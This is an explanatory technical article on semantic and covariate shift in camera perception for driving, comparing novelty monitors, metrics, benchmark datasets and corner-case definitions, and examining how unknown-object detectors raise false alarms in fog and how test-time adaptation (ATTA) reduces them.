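# Semantic shift and covariate shift in driving perception: which novelties should a monitor flag?

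## What are semantic shift and covariate shift, and what does a perception monitor do?

Driver-assistance and self-driving systems use neural networks to identify the drivable surface, cars and people in camera images. Engineers train these perception networks on labelled images, and the networks can be very accurate on similar images. On unfamiliar images, accuracy may drop without any outward sign, because a network can return a wrong answer with the same high confidence as a right one. A perception monitor runs beside the network and flags inputs or outputs that the rest of the vehicle should not trust. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, add that a monitor should also start a corrective action, such as braking, before a bad prediction leads to an accident.

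Images can differ from the training set in two main ways. In semantic shift, images contain object types that are not among the network's training classes, such as a kangaroo when the network was trained on European cities. In covariate shift, also called domain shift, the object types stay the same but the images look different because of a new place, season, weather, light or camera. Researchers describe both as out of distribution (OOD), which only means that the images are unlike the training data by some criterion. Authors often don't state the criterion, which causes a good deal of confusion.

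### Why a network answers when it has no class for the object

The two main tasks in camera perception are semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and object detection, which draws a box around each object and gives the box a class and a confidence. Both use a fixed list of classes, usually the one from Cityscapes, the collection of street images on which most researchers in this field train their networks. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) defines 30 classes but excludes the rarest from evaluation, leaving 19. These include road, car and person, but no animals.

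For each pixel, a segmentation network computes one number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to one over the listed classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) gives this limit as the reason for building detectors of unknown objects. A dog's pixels must therefore get one of the listed labels, perhaps road or person. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a strong segmentation network labelling a tiger "person" with high confidence. Object detectors can also fail by drawing no box at all, so that the vehicle ignores the object (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*).

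A classifier's confidence often falls on novel inputs, but not dependably. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. For example, if the top logit is 3 higher than the next, the top class gets about 20 times the probability of the second.

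### The two shifts in symbols

Let $P(X,Y)$ be the training distribution over images $X$ and labels $Y$, and $Q(X,Y)$ the distribution that the vehicle encounters on the road. Covariate shift means that $Q(X) \neq P(X)$ while the set of labels stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds the condition $Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X)$, which means that a given image would get the same label under both distributions. Semantic shift means that $Q$ contains labels outside the training set.

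Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a shift in the labels also shifts the images, since a kangaroo changes the pixels too. $Q(X) \neq P(X)$ therefore holds for both semantic and covariate shift, so a monitor that tests only whether the images have changed cannot tell a new animal from new weather. The two shifts are independent only if covariate shift means a change in the look of scenes and known objects, rather than any change in the pixels.

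Papers also differ on what "semantic shift" means. The more common meaning is the appearance of new classes, as in Yang and colleagues and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Ferreira and colleagues call a new class "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for odd members of known classes, such as an overturned truck, which don't fit neatly into either definition above. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift as a change in the labels given the image while $P(X)$ stays fixed. Taken literally, that describes old pictures with new labels, but their benchmark uses pictures of held-out classes, whose pixels also differ.

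With two axes there are four combinations. For a network trained on Cityscapes, whose makers filmed in fifty cities by day and in good weather according to *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020), they might look like this:

| | Familiar look | Changed look |
|---|---|---|
| **Known object types only** | Cars and pedestrians on a dry European street at noon | The same traffic at night in falling snow |
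| **An object type outside the list** | A dog crossing the dry street at noon | A kangaroo on an Australian country road after dark |

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls known objects with a changed appearance "covariate-shifted ID" (ID for in-distribution), a case that earlier benchmarks had largely left out. The case matters because it requires a different response from semantic shift. A car in snow is still a car, so a correct answer exists and the network should find it. Research on domain generalisation trains networks to keep working under covariate shift that was absent from the training data. The network's list of classes contains no correct answer for the dog, so the best it can do is decline to give one. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* calls for both abilities in the same model.

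### Two types of monitor

An unknown-object detector scores each pixel or region for whether it belongs to an object outside the known classes. Thresholding these scores produces a mask that marks each pixel as known or unknown, which the planner can use to locate the unknown object and steer around it. A whole-image monitor gives the entire frame one novelty score. It can detect fog or a foreign city, but it doesn't show where in the image the novelty is.

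The two types of monitor also tend to use different information. Most unknown-object detectors read the perception network's own logits or internal features. The whole-image monitor in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) runs each frame through a separate vision foundation model, a large image network pre-trained on broad data. Such a monitor needs no access to the perception network, which helps when a supplier keeps that network's internals secret, but it gives no direct evidence of how well the network performs on the frame.

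In either type, a score triggers an alarm when it crosses a chosen threshold. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, set the threshold using only normal data, so that a high fraction of normal inputs pass. By default, Chan and colleagues choose the threshold that best balances precision and recall on labelled unknown objects. That works for a benchmark, but a manufacturer cannot tune a threshold on objects that nobody has photographed.

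### Three families of score

The oldest score is softmax confidence, the largest of the probabilities:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

A monitor based on softmax confidence treats low confidence as a sign of novelty. Suppose a network has three classes (road, car, person) and gives a pixel on a car the logits (1, 9, 2). The exponentials add up to about 8,113, of which "car" contributes 8,103, so the confidence is 0.999. A pixel on a deer then gets the logits (−4, 4, −3). Each is lower by 5, but softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits, so the confidence is again 0.999.

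The energy score keeps what the softmax throws away. It is the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials (the log-sum-exp), here with the usual temperature setting of 1:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c}$$

The car pixel has an energy of −9.0 and the deer pixel −4.0. High energy indicates novelty, so a threshold of −7 flags the deer but not the car. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They also show that the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two partly cancel when added, which makes softmax confidence less useful for detecting novelty.

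Across six sets of foreign images, a classifier for small photographs accepted an average of 51% as normal when using softmax and 33% when using energy. On pictures of textures, however, energy was slightly worse than softmax at ranking foreign images against normal ones. A known weakness of energy is that some classes receive larger logits than others whatever the input, so part of the score reflects the class rather than the image. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

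A third family ignores the final scores and looks at the feature vector $f$, the list of numbers by which a network represents an image or pixel internally. The simplest version measures the angle between $f$ and the mean training feature $\bar f$:

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \frac{f \cdot \bar f}{\lVert f \rVert \, \lVert \bar f \rVert}$$

With $\bar f = (0.8, 0.6)$, a sunny frame at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and a foggy frame at (0, 1) scores 0.60. The Mahalanobis distance goes a step further and allows for how widely each class spreads in each direction:

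$$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (f-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the centre of class $c$ and $\Sigma_c$ is its covariance. If a class is centred at the origin with a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the point (2, 0) is at Mahalanobis distance 1 and the point (0, 2) is at distance 2, although both are at Euclidean distance 2.

Density models estimate how common a feature is in the training data. One that Keser and colleagues test is a mixture of bell curves with weights $\pi_k$:

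$$s_{\text{density}}(x) = \log \sum_k \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(f \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

If a single feature's training values cluster equally around 0 and 6, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster, a frame at 0 gets a log-density of −1.6 and a frame at 3 gets −5.4. A monitor based on distance to the mean would rate the frame at 3 as the most normal possible, because 3 is the average of the training set. A normalising flow, the study's other density model, replaces the bell curves with a learned invertible transformation and can fit more irregular shapes.

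### How researchers grade a monitor

In an example with six pixels, two belong to a dog and have novelty scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The other four belong to known classes and have scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

AUROC is the chance that a random novel pixel scores higher than a random normal one. The dog pixel scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.88; guessing would give 0.5. Average precision (AP) is the average, over the dog pixels, of the share of pixels ranked so far that are dog. That share is 1/1 at the first dog pixel and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 0.83.

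AUROC and AP differ most when novel pixels are rare. Replacing each normal pixel with a hundred copies leaves AUROC at 0.88 but lowers AP to 0.51, because a hundred false alarms now rank between the first dog pixel and the second. Blum and colleagues rank detectors by AP because unknown objects usually fill a tiny part of the frame.

FPR95 is the error rate on one group at the threshold that handles 95% of the other group correctly, and papers differ on which group is which. In most work on unknown objects, including Chan and colleagues and the survey *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025), the threshold must catch 95% of the novel pixels, and FPR95 is the share of normal pixels falsely flagged. In the toy example, catching both dog pixels also flags one of the four normal pixels, so FPR95 is 25%. Keser and colleagues instead require that 95% of normal frames pass, and their FPR95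 is the share of novel frames that also pass, which are misses. Liu and colleagues do the same for photographs. Under this definition, all four normal pixels in the toy example must pass, and the dog pixel at 0.6 passes too, so FPR95 is 50%.

Papers can report similar FPR95 values that measure opposite errors. Chan and colleagues report an FPR95 of 16.6% for softmax confidence on their road-obstacle images, meaning that the detector wrongly flags a sixth of the clear-road pixels. Keser and colleagues report 16% for the best monitor they tested on another set of road hazards, but there it means that about a sixth of the hazard frames pass as normal. Even when FPR95 measures false alarms, a detector with a low value can still flag far more clear road than obstacle. In the images from Chan and colleagues, obstacles cover 0.12% of the picture area and clear road covers 39%, so the detector wrongly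 flags roughly 57 pixels for every obstacle pixel it catches, and its AP is only 15.7%.

Pixel measures also give more weight to large objects, so Chan and colleagues count whole objects too. Their best detector has a pixel-level AP of 85% but scores 54% on an object-level measure that combines precision and recall.

The last common measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU), measures the accuracy of the perception network, not the monitor. For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that either the network or the human annotator assigned to that class, then averages the results over classes. If a ten-pixel image has six road pixels and four car pixels, and the network labels one car pixel as road, road scores 6/7, car scores 3/4 and mIoU is 0.80. The average covers only the listed classes, so a high mIoU is no evidence about unknown objects. Blum and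 colleagues report it alongside AP to check whether a detector's training has harmed ordinary segmentation.

### The datasets

The training images usually come from Cityscapes, which has 5,000 images with fine labels and 20,000 with coarse ones. The other datasets serve as tests outside Cityscapes or as alternative training sets.

- Lost and Found: small real obstacles on German streets in clear weather, filmed with the same setup as Cityscapes.
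- Fishyscapes: Cityscapes scenes with foreign objects pasted in, some under synthetic fog, plus a relabelled part of Lost and Found.
- RoadAnomaly: 60 photographs from the web that show animals, rocks, tyres and other unexpected things on or near roads.
- SegmentMeIfYouCan: 100 varied web images with unknown objects anywhere in the scene (RoadAnomaly21) and 327 images of obstacles on the road itself (RoadObstacle21).
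- ACDC: real street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, with clear-weather images for comparison.
- MUAD: computer-generated driving scenes with varied weather and light, some of which contain objects outside the training classes.
- Indian Driving Dataset: Indian roads, where both the look of the scene and some of the object types differ from Cityscapes.
- A2D2: recordings by the carmaker Audi on German roads.
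- BDD100K: American driving video in clear weather, rain and snow, by day and at night.
- KITTI-360: suburban streets around Karlsruhe in Germany, recorded with cameras and laser scanners.

Nearly all of these tests use another dataset as the standard for what is normal. A carmaker has its own standard, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather, light and speed, that engineers design a driving system to handle. A snowy street is novel relative to Cityscapes, but it may be well within the ODD of a car made for the Norwegian market.

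## Where does the distinction blur on a real road?

For a network trained on the Cityscapes classes, a cow on the road is semantic shift, because those classes include no animals. If engineers add an "animal" class and retrain the network with pictures of horses and dogs, the same cow becomes an unfamiliar-looking member of a known class, which is covariate shift. Many road situations can switch between the two kinds when the class list changes, and a few fit neither.

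### How the label list decides

Wang and colleagues call an attribute of an image semantic if the category label depends on it, and covariate if it can vary freely without changing the label. For a system that has learned to recognise cars by day, they count a bicycle as semantic shift and night as covariate shift. Applying this test requires knowing the system's labels. The colour of a traffic light is covariate for a network whose only label is "traffic light", but semantic for one that must report red, amber or green.

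The table applies the test to six cases, each under two possible lists.

| Case | Covariate shift if the list has | Semantic shift if the list has |
|---|---|---|
| A new design of e-scooter | "e-scooter" or "two-wheeler" | only "bicycle" and "motorcycle" |
| An overturned lorry | "truck" | "truck front", "truck side" and "truck rear" |
| A pedestrian in a costume | "person" | "police officer" and "road worker", with no class for other people |
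| A traffic light without power | "traffic light" | "red", "amber" and "green" |
| A snow-covered lane | "road" | "dry road" and "wet road" |
| A cow in a city | "animal" | no animals |

The same new object can be covariate shift under broad classes and semantic shift under narrow ones. Suppose that 1% of the labelled objects in a training set are traffic lights, all of them lit. If all traffic lights share one class, an unlit light has a label probability of 0.01 and is covariate shift. If engineers split the class into red, amber and green, with shares of 0.005, 0.001 and 0.004, an unlit light has a label probability of 0 and is semantic shift. With only the classes "free road" and "obstacle", every solid object has a class, whereas with a class for each model of lorry, every new model is semantic shift.

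Merging classes into broader ones gives some novel objects a correct label, but it doesn't make the network any better at recognizing them. A network that learned "two-wheeler" from bicycles and motorcycles may still miss an e-scooter, though more training could now teach it the right label. Merging also discards information that the planner may need. A shared label for cows and crates, for example, doesn't indicate that a cow can walk into the car's path.

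Annotators may also disagree about how to label a person in a cow costume. One who spots the person writes "person", and one who doesn't may write "animal" or leave the region unlabelled. The usual condition for covariate shift, that an image keeps the same label under both distributions, assumes that annotators would agree.

Even carefully built lists produce doubtful cases. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found benchmarks that treat "African bush elephant" as new because the training class is "African elephant", and "corn" as new although "food" is a known class. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Their alternative is to measure how far an image has shifted. They start from CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions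 in a single feature space, and rotate that space so that one half of each feature vector reflects content and the other half reflects style. The semantic shift of an image $x$ is then its distance to the nearest training image $x'$ in the content half:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x'} \text{dist}(x_{\text{sem}}, x'_{\text{sem}})$$

Covariate shift is the same distance measured in the style half. With eight levels on each axis, the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, but changed little with covariate shift. However, many detectors treated style as novel on generated pictures in drastic styles, such as papercut. These pictures show single subjects rather than traffic, but the scale suits the road cases, since an e-scooter is presumably a short way from a bicycle and a cow is further from anything in Cityscapes. The scale still depends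 on a label list. Long and colleagues fit the rotation to short texts that combine a noun from ImageNet's labels with a phrase about style, so those nouns determine what counts as content. A monitor would also still need a threshold, so the heap problem remains.

### Definitions based on the training data

Engineers call rare and difficult driving situations corner cases, and have usually defined them by example. The examples can age badly. One taxonomy lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the most automated systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out this contradiction and define corner cases by the training data instead. With $P$ again as the training distribution, a new image $\tilde x$ with label $\tilde y$ is a corner case if $P(\tilde x, \tilde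 y) \approx 0$. It is a semantic corner case if

$$P_Y(\tilde y) \approx 0, \qquad P_X(\tilde x_{\text{part}}) \approx 0, \qquad P_X(\tilde x) > 0$$

and a covariate corner case if

$$P_X(\tilde x) \approx 0, \qquad P_Y(\tilde y) > 0$$

A cow on a dry Cityscapes street is a semantic corner case. The training set contains neither its label nor image patches that look like it, though the frame as a whole looks ordinary. Fog is a covariate corner case because it changes the whole frame but not the labels, and a cow in fog combines both kinds.

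Schmidt and colleagues map an older five-level taxonomy onto semantic and covariate shift. In the table, brackets mark a qualified yes, and an asterisk marks cases that also require a change in driving behaviour or information from earlier frames.

| Level | What happens | Semantic | Covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | One or a few pixels fall outside the expected range | | yes |
| Pixel | Many pixels do, as in overexposure | | yes |
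| Domain | The look changes strongly and constantly, as in fog or a new location | | yes |
| Object | An unknown object appears, such as an unfamiliar animal | yes | |
| Scene | Known objects appear in an unseen quantity | (yes) | yes |
| Scene | A known object appears in an unusual place | (yes) | yes |
| Scenario | The training data lack the situation, and a collision is likely | (yes)* | (yes)* |
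| Scenario | The training data lack it, but the risk is no higher | (yes) | (yes) |
| Scenario | The training data contain it, but it is still risky | * | * |

The domain and object levels fit the distinction well. The scene level is less settled, because the paper's text assigns it to semantic corner cases but its table marks it more firmly as covariate. A cow in a city is a scene-level case if the network learned to recognize cows on country roads. According to Schmidt and colleagues, such a cow acts like an unknown object if the model depends on location, and is not a corner case if it doesn't. Whether the cow counts as a corner case therefore depends on the model, and they criticize an earlier definition for the same dependence.

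At the scenario level, part of the difficulty comes from what the image doesn't show. A child may step out from behind a parked car, and no frame shows the child beforehand. Schmidt and colleagues call these observability corner cases and leave them to future work. The snow-covered lane is a similar case for a network that traces lane lines. The network has every class it needs, but snow hides the lines, so the car has to locate them using a map, earlier frames or the tracks of other vehicles.

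The verbal definition of a semantic corner case and its formula can give different results for a new design of e-scooter. The verbal definition includes unknown variants of known categories, so it covers the new design. The formula requires a label probability near zero, but the label "e-scooter" has a positive probability if the training set contains any e-scooters. The definition and the formula agree only if the label list has a separate class for each design.

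Checking whether $P \approx 0$ also requires estimating $P$, because almost no new image exactly matches one in a finite training set. This is usually done by fitting a smooth density, but *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains that an input can then have high density even if no training sample resembles it. In a bell curve with 1,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1, nearly all samples are about 32 units from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, about $e^{500}$ times higher than at a typical sample, yet practically no samples fall there.

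### Is covariate shift always global?

Schmidt and colleagues assume that covariate corner cases affect the whole frame and semantic ones affect only part of it, and they call this a simplification. The assumption lets them assign unknown objects to a pixel-level detector and changed conditions to a whole-image monitor.

A car painted in a colour missing from the training set breaks the assumption. Its label is common, so it isn't a semantic corner case, and if "the frame" means the image's overall look, it isn't a covariate one either, because the frame is ordinary. The same is true of the costumed pedestrian and the overturned lorry. An unknown-object detector that works as intended should not flag any of the three, since their classes are known, and a whole-image monitor may not detect such a small change. In the sensor-failure test by Schmidt and colleagues, white boxes covering less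 than 0.7% of the image went undetected too often to be included in the results. Their own table also contains a local covariate case, the handful of faulty pixels.

The definitions work only if $P_X(\tilde x)$ refers to a coarse summary of the frame, such as the average of its features. If it refers to the whole image, a frame with a strangely coloured car is improbable, since no training frame contains such a car, and the covariate label fits. But an image can't be more probable than one of its parts, so a frame with a never-seen cow would be improbable too, and would fail the condition $P_X(\tilde x) > 0$ in the definition of semantic shift.

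A flooded street breaks the assumption in the opposite way. Cityscapes has no class for water, so the flood is a semantic change, but it may fill half the frame. Under the formulas it counts as both semantic and covariate shift, even if the light, the weather and the camera are all normal. An annotator might also label the water "road", because there is a road underneath. The flood would then be pure covariate shift. Because that label doesn't distinguish a flooded road from a dry one, a network that learned to ignore the water would be correct by its labels even as the car drove into deep water.

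### A definition without labels

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, avoid the label list altogether by splitting each image into coarse content and fine detail. A slight blur gives the low-frequency part $x_L$, and subtracting it from the image leaves the high-frequency part $x_H = x - x_L$. In semantic shift, the distribution of $x_L$ changes while the detail that goes with a given coarse image stays about the same. In covariate shift, the coarse content keeps its distribution and the detail changes:

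$$P(x_L) \approx Q(x_L), \qquad P(x_H \mid x_L) \neq Q(x_H \mid x_L)$$

This split suits sensor noise, which adds grain and leaves the coarse image alone, but it suits weather and light much less well. For example, a dark road might have a brightness of 0.2 and a pale car 0.8, in a fog that mixes every pixel half and half with white (1.0). The road becomes 0.6 and the car 0.9. The coarse image is much brighter and the contrast has halved, so both parts have changed and neither definition fits. Uniform brightening is a worse case because it changes only the coarse image, so a sunnier afternoon comes close to the definition of semantic shift. A cow so distant that it covers only two pixels mostly disappears in the blur and counts largely as detail, so it would change from covariate to semantic shift as the camera got closer.

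Viviers and colleagues nevertheless count fog and contrast as covariate shift in their experiments, which use small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects. Their detector estimates how probable the detail is, given the coarse image. Averaged over five levels of severity, its AUROC was 100% for random noise, 19% for fog and 10% for changed contrast. A value far below 50% means that the detector rated the altered pictures as more normal than the originals, because its underlying model assigns high probability to faint detail. Adding a second score, based on how steeply the probability changes around the image, raised the AUROC for contrast to between 55% and 96%, depending on severity. Better scoring can therefore correct much of the detection failure, but the definition still treats the change in brightness on a sunny day as more like a new object, such as a cow, than like sensor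 noise.

### What counts as novel changes with the training set

Some of the confusion comes from the term "out of distribution" (OOD). Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that researchers use it for several different things, and may therefore mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They criticise the standard definition, a difference in distribution, and instead distinguish between transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) gives their warning some empirical support, finding that detectors reliably catch only the kinds of shift they were designed for.

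A difference in distribution is also an awkward criterion for a monitor, which has to judge one frame at a time. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the language of distribution shift suits averages over many inputs. If a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians, for example, the distribution has changed, but each frame may still look familiar. They treat a network's domain of competence separately, because a network can fail on rare inputs even when the distribution hasn't changed. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) goes further and proposes that monitors detect the network's errors instead of novelty.

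What counts as novel changes with the training set. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definitions, any situation that engineers add to the training data stops being a corner case, so ordinary rain is not a covariate corner case for a network trained in rain and snow. Objects can also appear in training images without a usable label. The eleven classes that Cityscapes excludes from its evaluation are missing from the usual label list, so objects in these classes look familiar but have no correct label. A monitor built on a foundation model also depends on that model's pre-training data, which probably includes many cows even if the carmaker's reference frames contain none.

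The distinction still helps engineers decide whether to collect more images for an existing class or add a new one, but the answer holds only for a given label list. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) make the related point about benchmarks that the novelties of practical interest are semantic ones "for a specified context", and that a picture doesn't qualify merely by coming from another dataset. For a perception monitor, that context has to include the label list and training set behind the version the car is running. A monitor that correctly flags every cow as an unknown object will be wrong to do so once an update teaches the network to recognise animals.

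## Do detectors of unknown objects raise false alarms in new conditions?

An unknown-object detector should ignore a road in fog, because "road" is one of the network's classes. Many detectors flag it anyway. Most of their scores measure the network's uncertainty, which rises for objects outside the class list but also for familiar things that are hard to see.

### How fog makes a road look unknown

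Fog mixes every pixel with pale grey, blur removes edges and fine texture, and a colour cast shifts the balance of red, green and blue. A network's early layers respond to edges, texture and colour, so their outputs change across the whole frame. The later layers then produce feature vectors that lie away from those the network learned for road, sky and cars. As a result, the logit of the correct class is usually lower and its lead over the other classes is smaller. *TestMate* (2026), a paper on networks that adapt during use, describes the usual result as high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over several classes.

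For example, a network with the classes road, car and person might give a pixel of dry road the logits (9, 2, 1). Its energy is −9.0, well below the threshold of −7 that separated a car from a deer in the earlier example. In fog the same pixel might get (4, 2, 1). The network still labels it "road", but the energy has risen to −4.2, so the detector raises an alarm. The deer in clear weather had an energy of −4.0, so a threshold would have to lie between −4.2 and −4.0 to pass the foggy road and still catch the deer. Softmax confidence has the same problem, since it falls from 0.999 to 0.84. Scores based on feature distance have it too, because fog changes the features.

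### A test with artificial fog, colour shifts and blur

In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) measured the effect of new conditions using Fishyscapes Static, the part of Fishyscapes with pasted-in objects. They made a second version of its 30 public images by adding smog, a colour shift and blur, each with a probability of one half, so about one image in eight was unchanged. Both versions contain the same objects.

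The test compared six detectors on the original and altered images. Four need no extra training: softmax confidence, entropy, the largest logit and energy. The other two, Meta-OOD and PEBAL, retrain the network on scenes with objects pasted in from other photo collections. Meta-OOD trains it to spread its probabilities over the classes for these objects, and PEBAL trains it to give them high energy. Each table cell gives the result for the original images, then for the altered ones, in per cent. FPR95 here is the share of known pixels that raise false alarms.

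| Detector | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.36 → 70.85 | 19.09 → 10.52 | 23.99 → 100.0 |
| Entropy | 93.14 → 71.23 | 26.77 → 14.32 | 23.31 → 100.0 |
| Largest logit | 95.66 → 74.13 | 38.64 → 23.60 | 18.26 → 89.94 |
| Energy | 95.90 → 74.02 | 41.68 → 22.36 | 17.78 → 89.94 |
| Meta-OOD | 97.56 → 78.34 | 72.91 → 52.31 | 13.57 → 100.0 |
| PEBAL | 99.61 → 67.63 | 92.08 → 57.02 | 1.52 → 97.17 |

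A 2048 by 1024 image has about 2.1 million pixels. If nearly all of them belong to known classes, PEBAL's false alarms grow from about 32,000 pixels to about 2 million, which covers almost the entire image and makes the mask useless to a planner.

These figures don't predict how much of the frame a car would flag in fog, because FPR95 sets a new threshold for each test set, while a car would keep the one its engineers chose beforehand. An FPR95 of 100% also means that the lowest-scoring 5% of unknown pixels scored no higher than practically all the known ones. Some pasted objects therefore had the lowest scores in the set, and a fixed threshold would miss them. Even so, Gao and colleagues' score maps mainly show false alarms, with high scores spread over ordinary parts of the scene.

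On the original images, PEBAL was the best of the six detectors by every measure. On the altered images, it had the lowest AUROC but still the highest AP. AP depends mostly on the highest-scoring pixels, and PEBAL probably still ranked those well in the images without fog.

Fog caused nearly all of the drop in performance. When Gao and colleagues applied the three changes separately, PEBAL's FPR95 was 2.07% with blur, 6.26% with the colour shift and 91.82% with fog. In fog its AUROC was 48.37%, slightly worse than guessing. A detector that works with a new camera's colours may still fail in fog, so "new conditions" is too broad a category for predicting false alarms.

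Segmentation also got worse, with mIoU on the known classes falling from 87.5% to 58.8%. The network must also have mislabelled some of the flagged pixels. Alarms on those pixels are false if the monitor is meant only to find unknown objects, but they could still be useful to the planner.

### Correcting the network for each image

Gao and colleagues' remedy, ATTA, adapts the network to each image as it arrives, without labels or advance knowledge of the weather. It first corrects the network's batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation. Normally these layers use means and standard deviations recorded during training, which no longer fit when fog changes the features.

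For each layer $l$, ATTA compares the image's own mean and standard deviation, $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l(x)$, with the recorded ones. It measures the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. The sum over all layers gives a probability $p$ that the image comes from unfamiliar conditions:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{b}\left[a + \sum_l \text{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_l(x),\sigma_l(x)) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_l^{\text{train}},\sigma_l^{\text{train}})\big)\right]\right)$$

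The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the variation in the training data. ATTA then blends the two sets of statistics in proportion to $p$:

$$\hat\mu_l = p\,\mu_l(x) + (1-p)\,\mu_l^{\text{train}}, \qquad \hat\sigma_l^2 = p\,\sigma_l^2(x) + (1-p)\,(\sigma_l^{\text{train}})^2$$

Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog halves both. A patch of road with a value of 3 in clear weather then drops to 1.5. Normalizing with the recorded training statistics turns 3 into +1 but 1.5 into −0.5, so later layers receive a very different input for the same road. With $p = 0.9$, the blended mean is 1.1 and the blended standard deviation is 0.57, so 1.5 becomes +0.7, which is much closer to the original +1.

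The second step retrains the last layers of the network on the image itself. The usual method reduces the entropy of every prediction, which makes the network more confident everywhere. That helps on a foggy road, where the most likely class is probably right. But on a dog, it turns an uncertain "road" prediction into a confident one and removes the uncertainty that the detector relies on.

ATTA therefore starts by estimating which pixels are unknown. Within an image, the novelty scores tend to form two humps, a large one for known classes and a small one for unknown objects. ATTA fits a bell curve to each hump and converts every score into a probability of being unknown, with 50% at the point where the curves cross. It treats pixels below 30% as known and pixels above 60% as unknown, and ignores the rest. A single update then makes the network more confident about the classes of the known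 pixels and about the novelty of the unknown ones. Because unknown pixels are rare, the update gives each of them more weight. The network returns to its original settings before the next image.

The table compares ATTA with two simpler methods, all applied to PEBAL. The first replaces the recorded statistics entirely with those of the image. The second, Tent, does the same and then reduces entropy everywhere. The values are FPR95 in per cent.

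| | Altered Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL alone | 97.17 | 4.76 | 44.58 |
| With the image's own statistics | 4.26 | 29.37 | 59.43 |
| With Tent | 4.43 | 29.54 | 60.0 |
| With ATTA | 2.94 | 4.48 | 33.59 |

On the altered images, ATTA also raised PEBAL's AUROC from 67.63% to 99.21% and brought mIoU back to 85.6%. But replacing the statistics alone removed most of the false alarms, which is good evidence that displaced features caused them. The same replacement worsened results on Lost and Found, where the scenes look much like Cityscapes. One image is such a small sample that a lorry filling half the view can change its averages even when the weather hasn't changed. ATTA avoids this problem by keeping $p$ low for familiar scenes.

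Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results of the simpler methods to lower scores on unknown objects. The table gives only weak support for this, since Tent is barely worse than replacing the statistics alone. A separate experiment on RoadAnomaly isolates the effect better. With only the blended statistics, FPR95 was 37.48%. Reducing entropy over the known classes without separating the unknown pixels raised it to 39.28%, whereas ATTA's selective version lowered it to 33.59%. Naive adaptation therefore seems to make unknown objects harder to detect, but the effect in this test was small.

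The result on RoadAnomaly is a better guide to real roads than the 2.94%, because Gao and colleagues chose ATTA's settings on the altered Fishyscapes images. RoadAnomaly includes village and mountain roads, snow, night scenes, unusual camera angles and blurred backgrounds, and even with ATTA the detector falsely flagged a third of its normal pixels. The gain was larger on RoadObstacle21, where FPR95 fell from 12.7% to 2.8%. Weaker detectors gained less on real images and sometimes got slightly worse. For example, the energy score's FPR95 rose from 41.78% to 43.32% on Lost and Found.

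These test sets also differ from ordinary driving in that most of their images contain an unknown object. ATTA fits a distribution with two peaks to the anomaly scores of every frame, even if the frame contains nothing unknown, so it might train the network to treat a patch of normal road as unknown.

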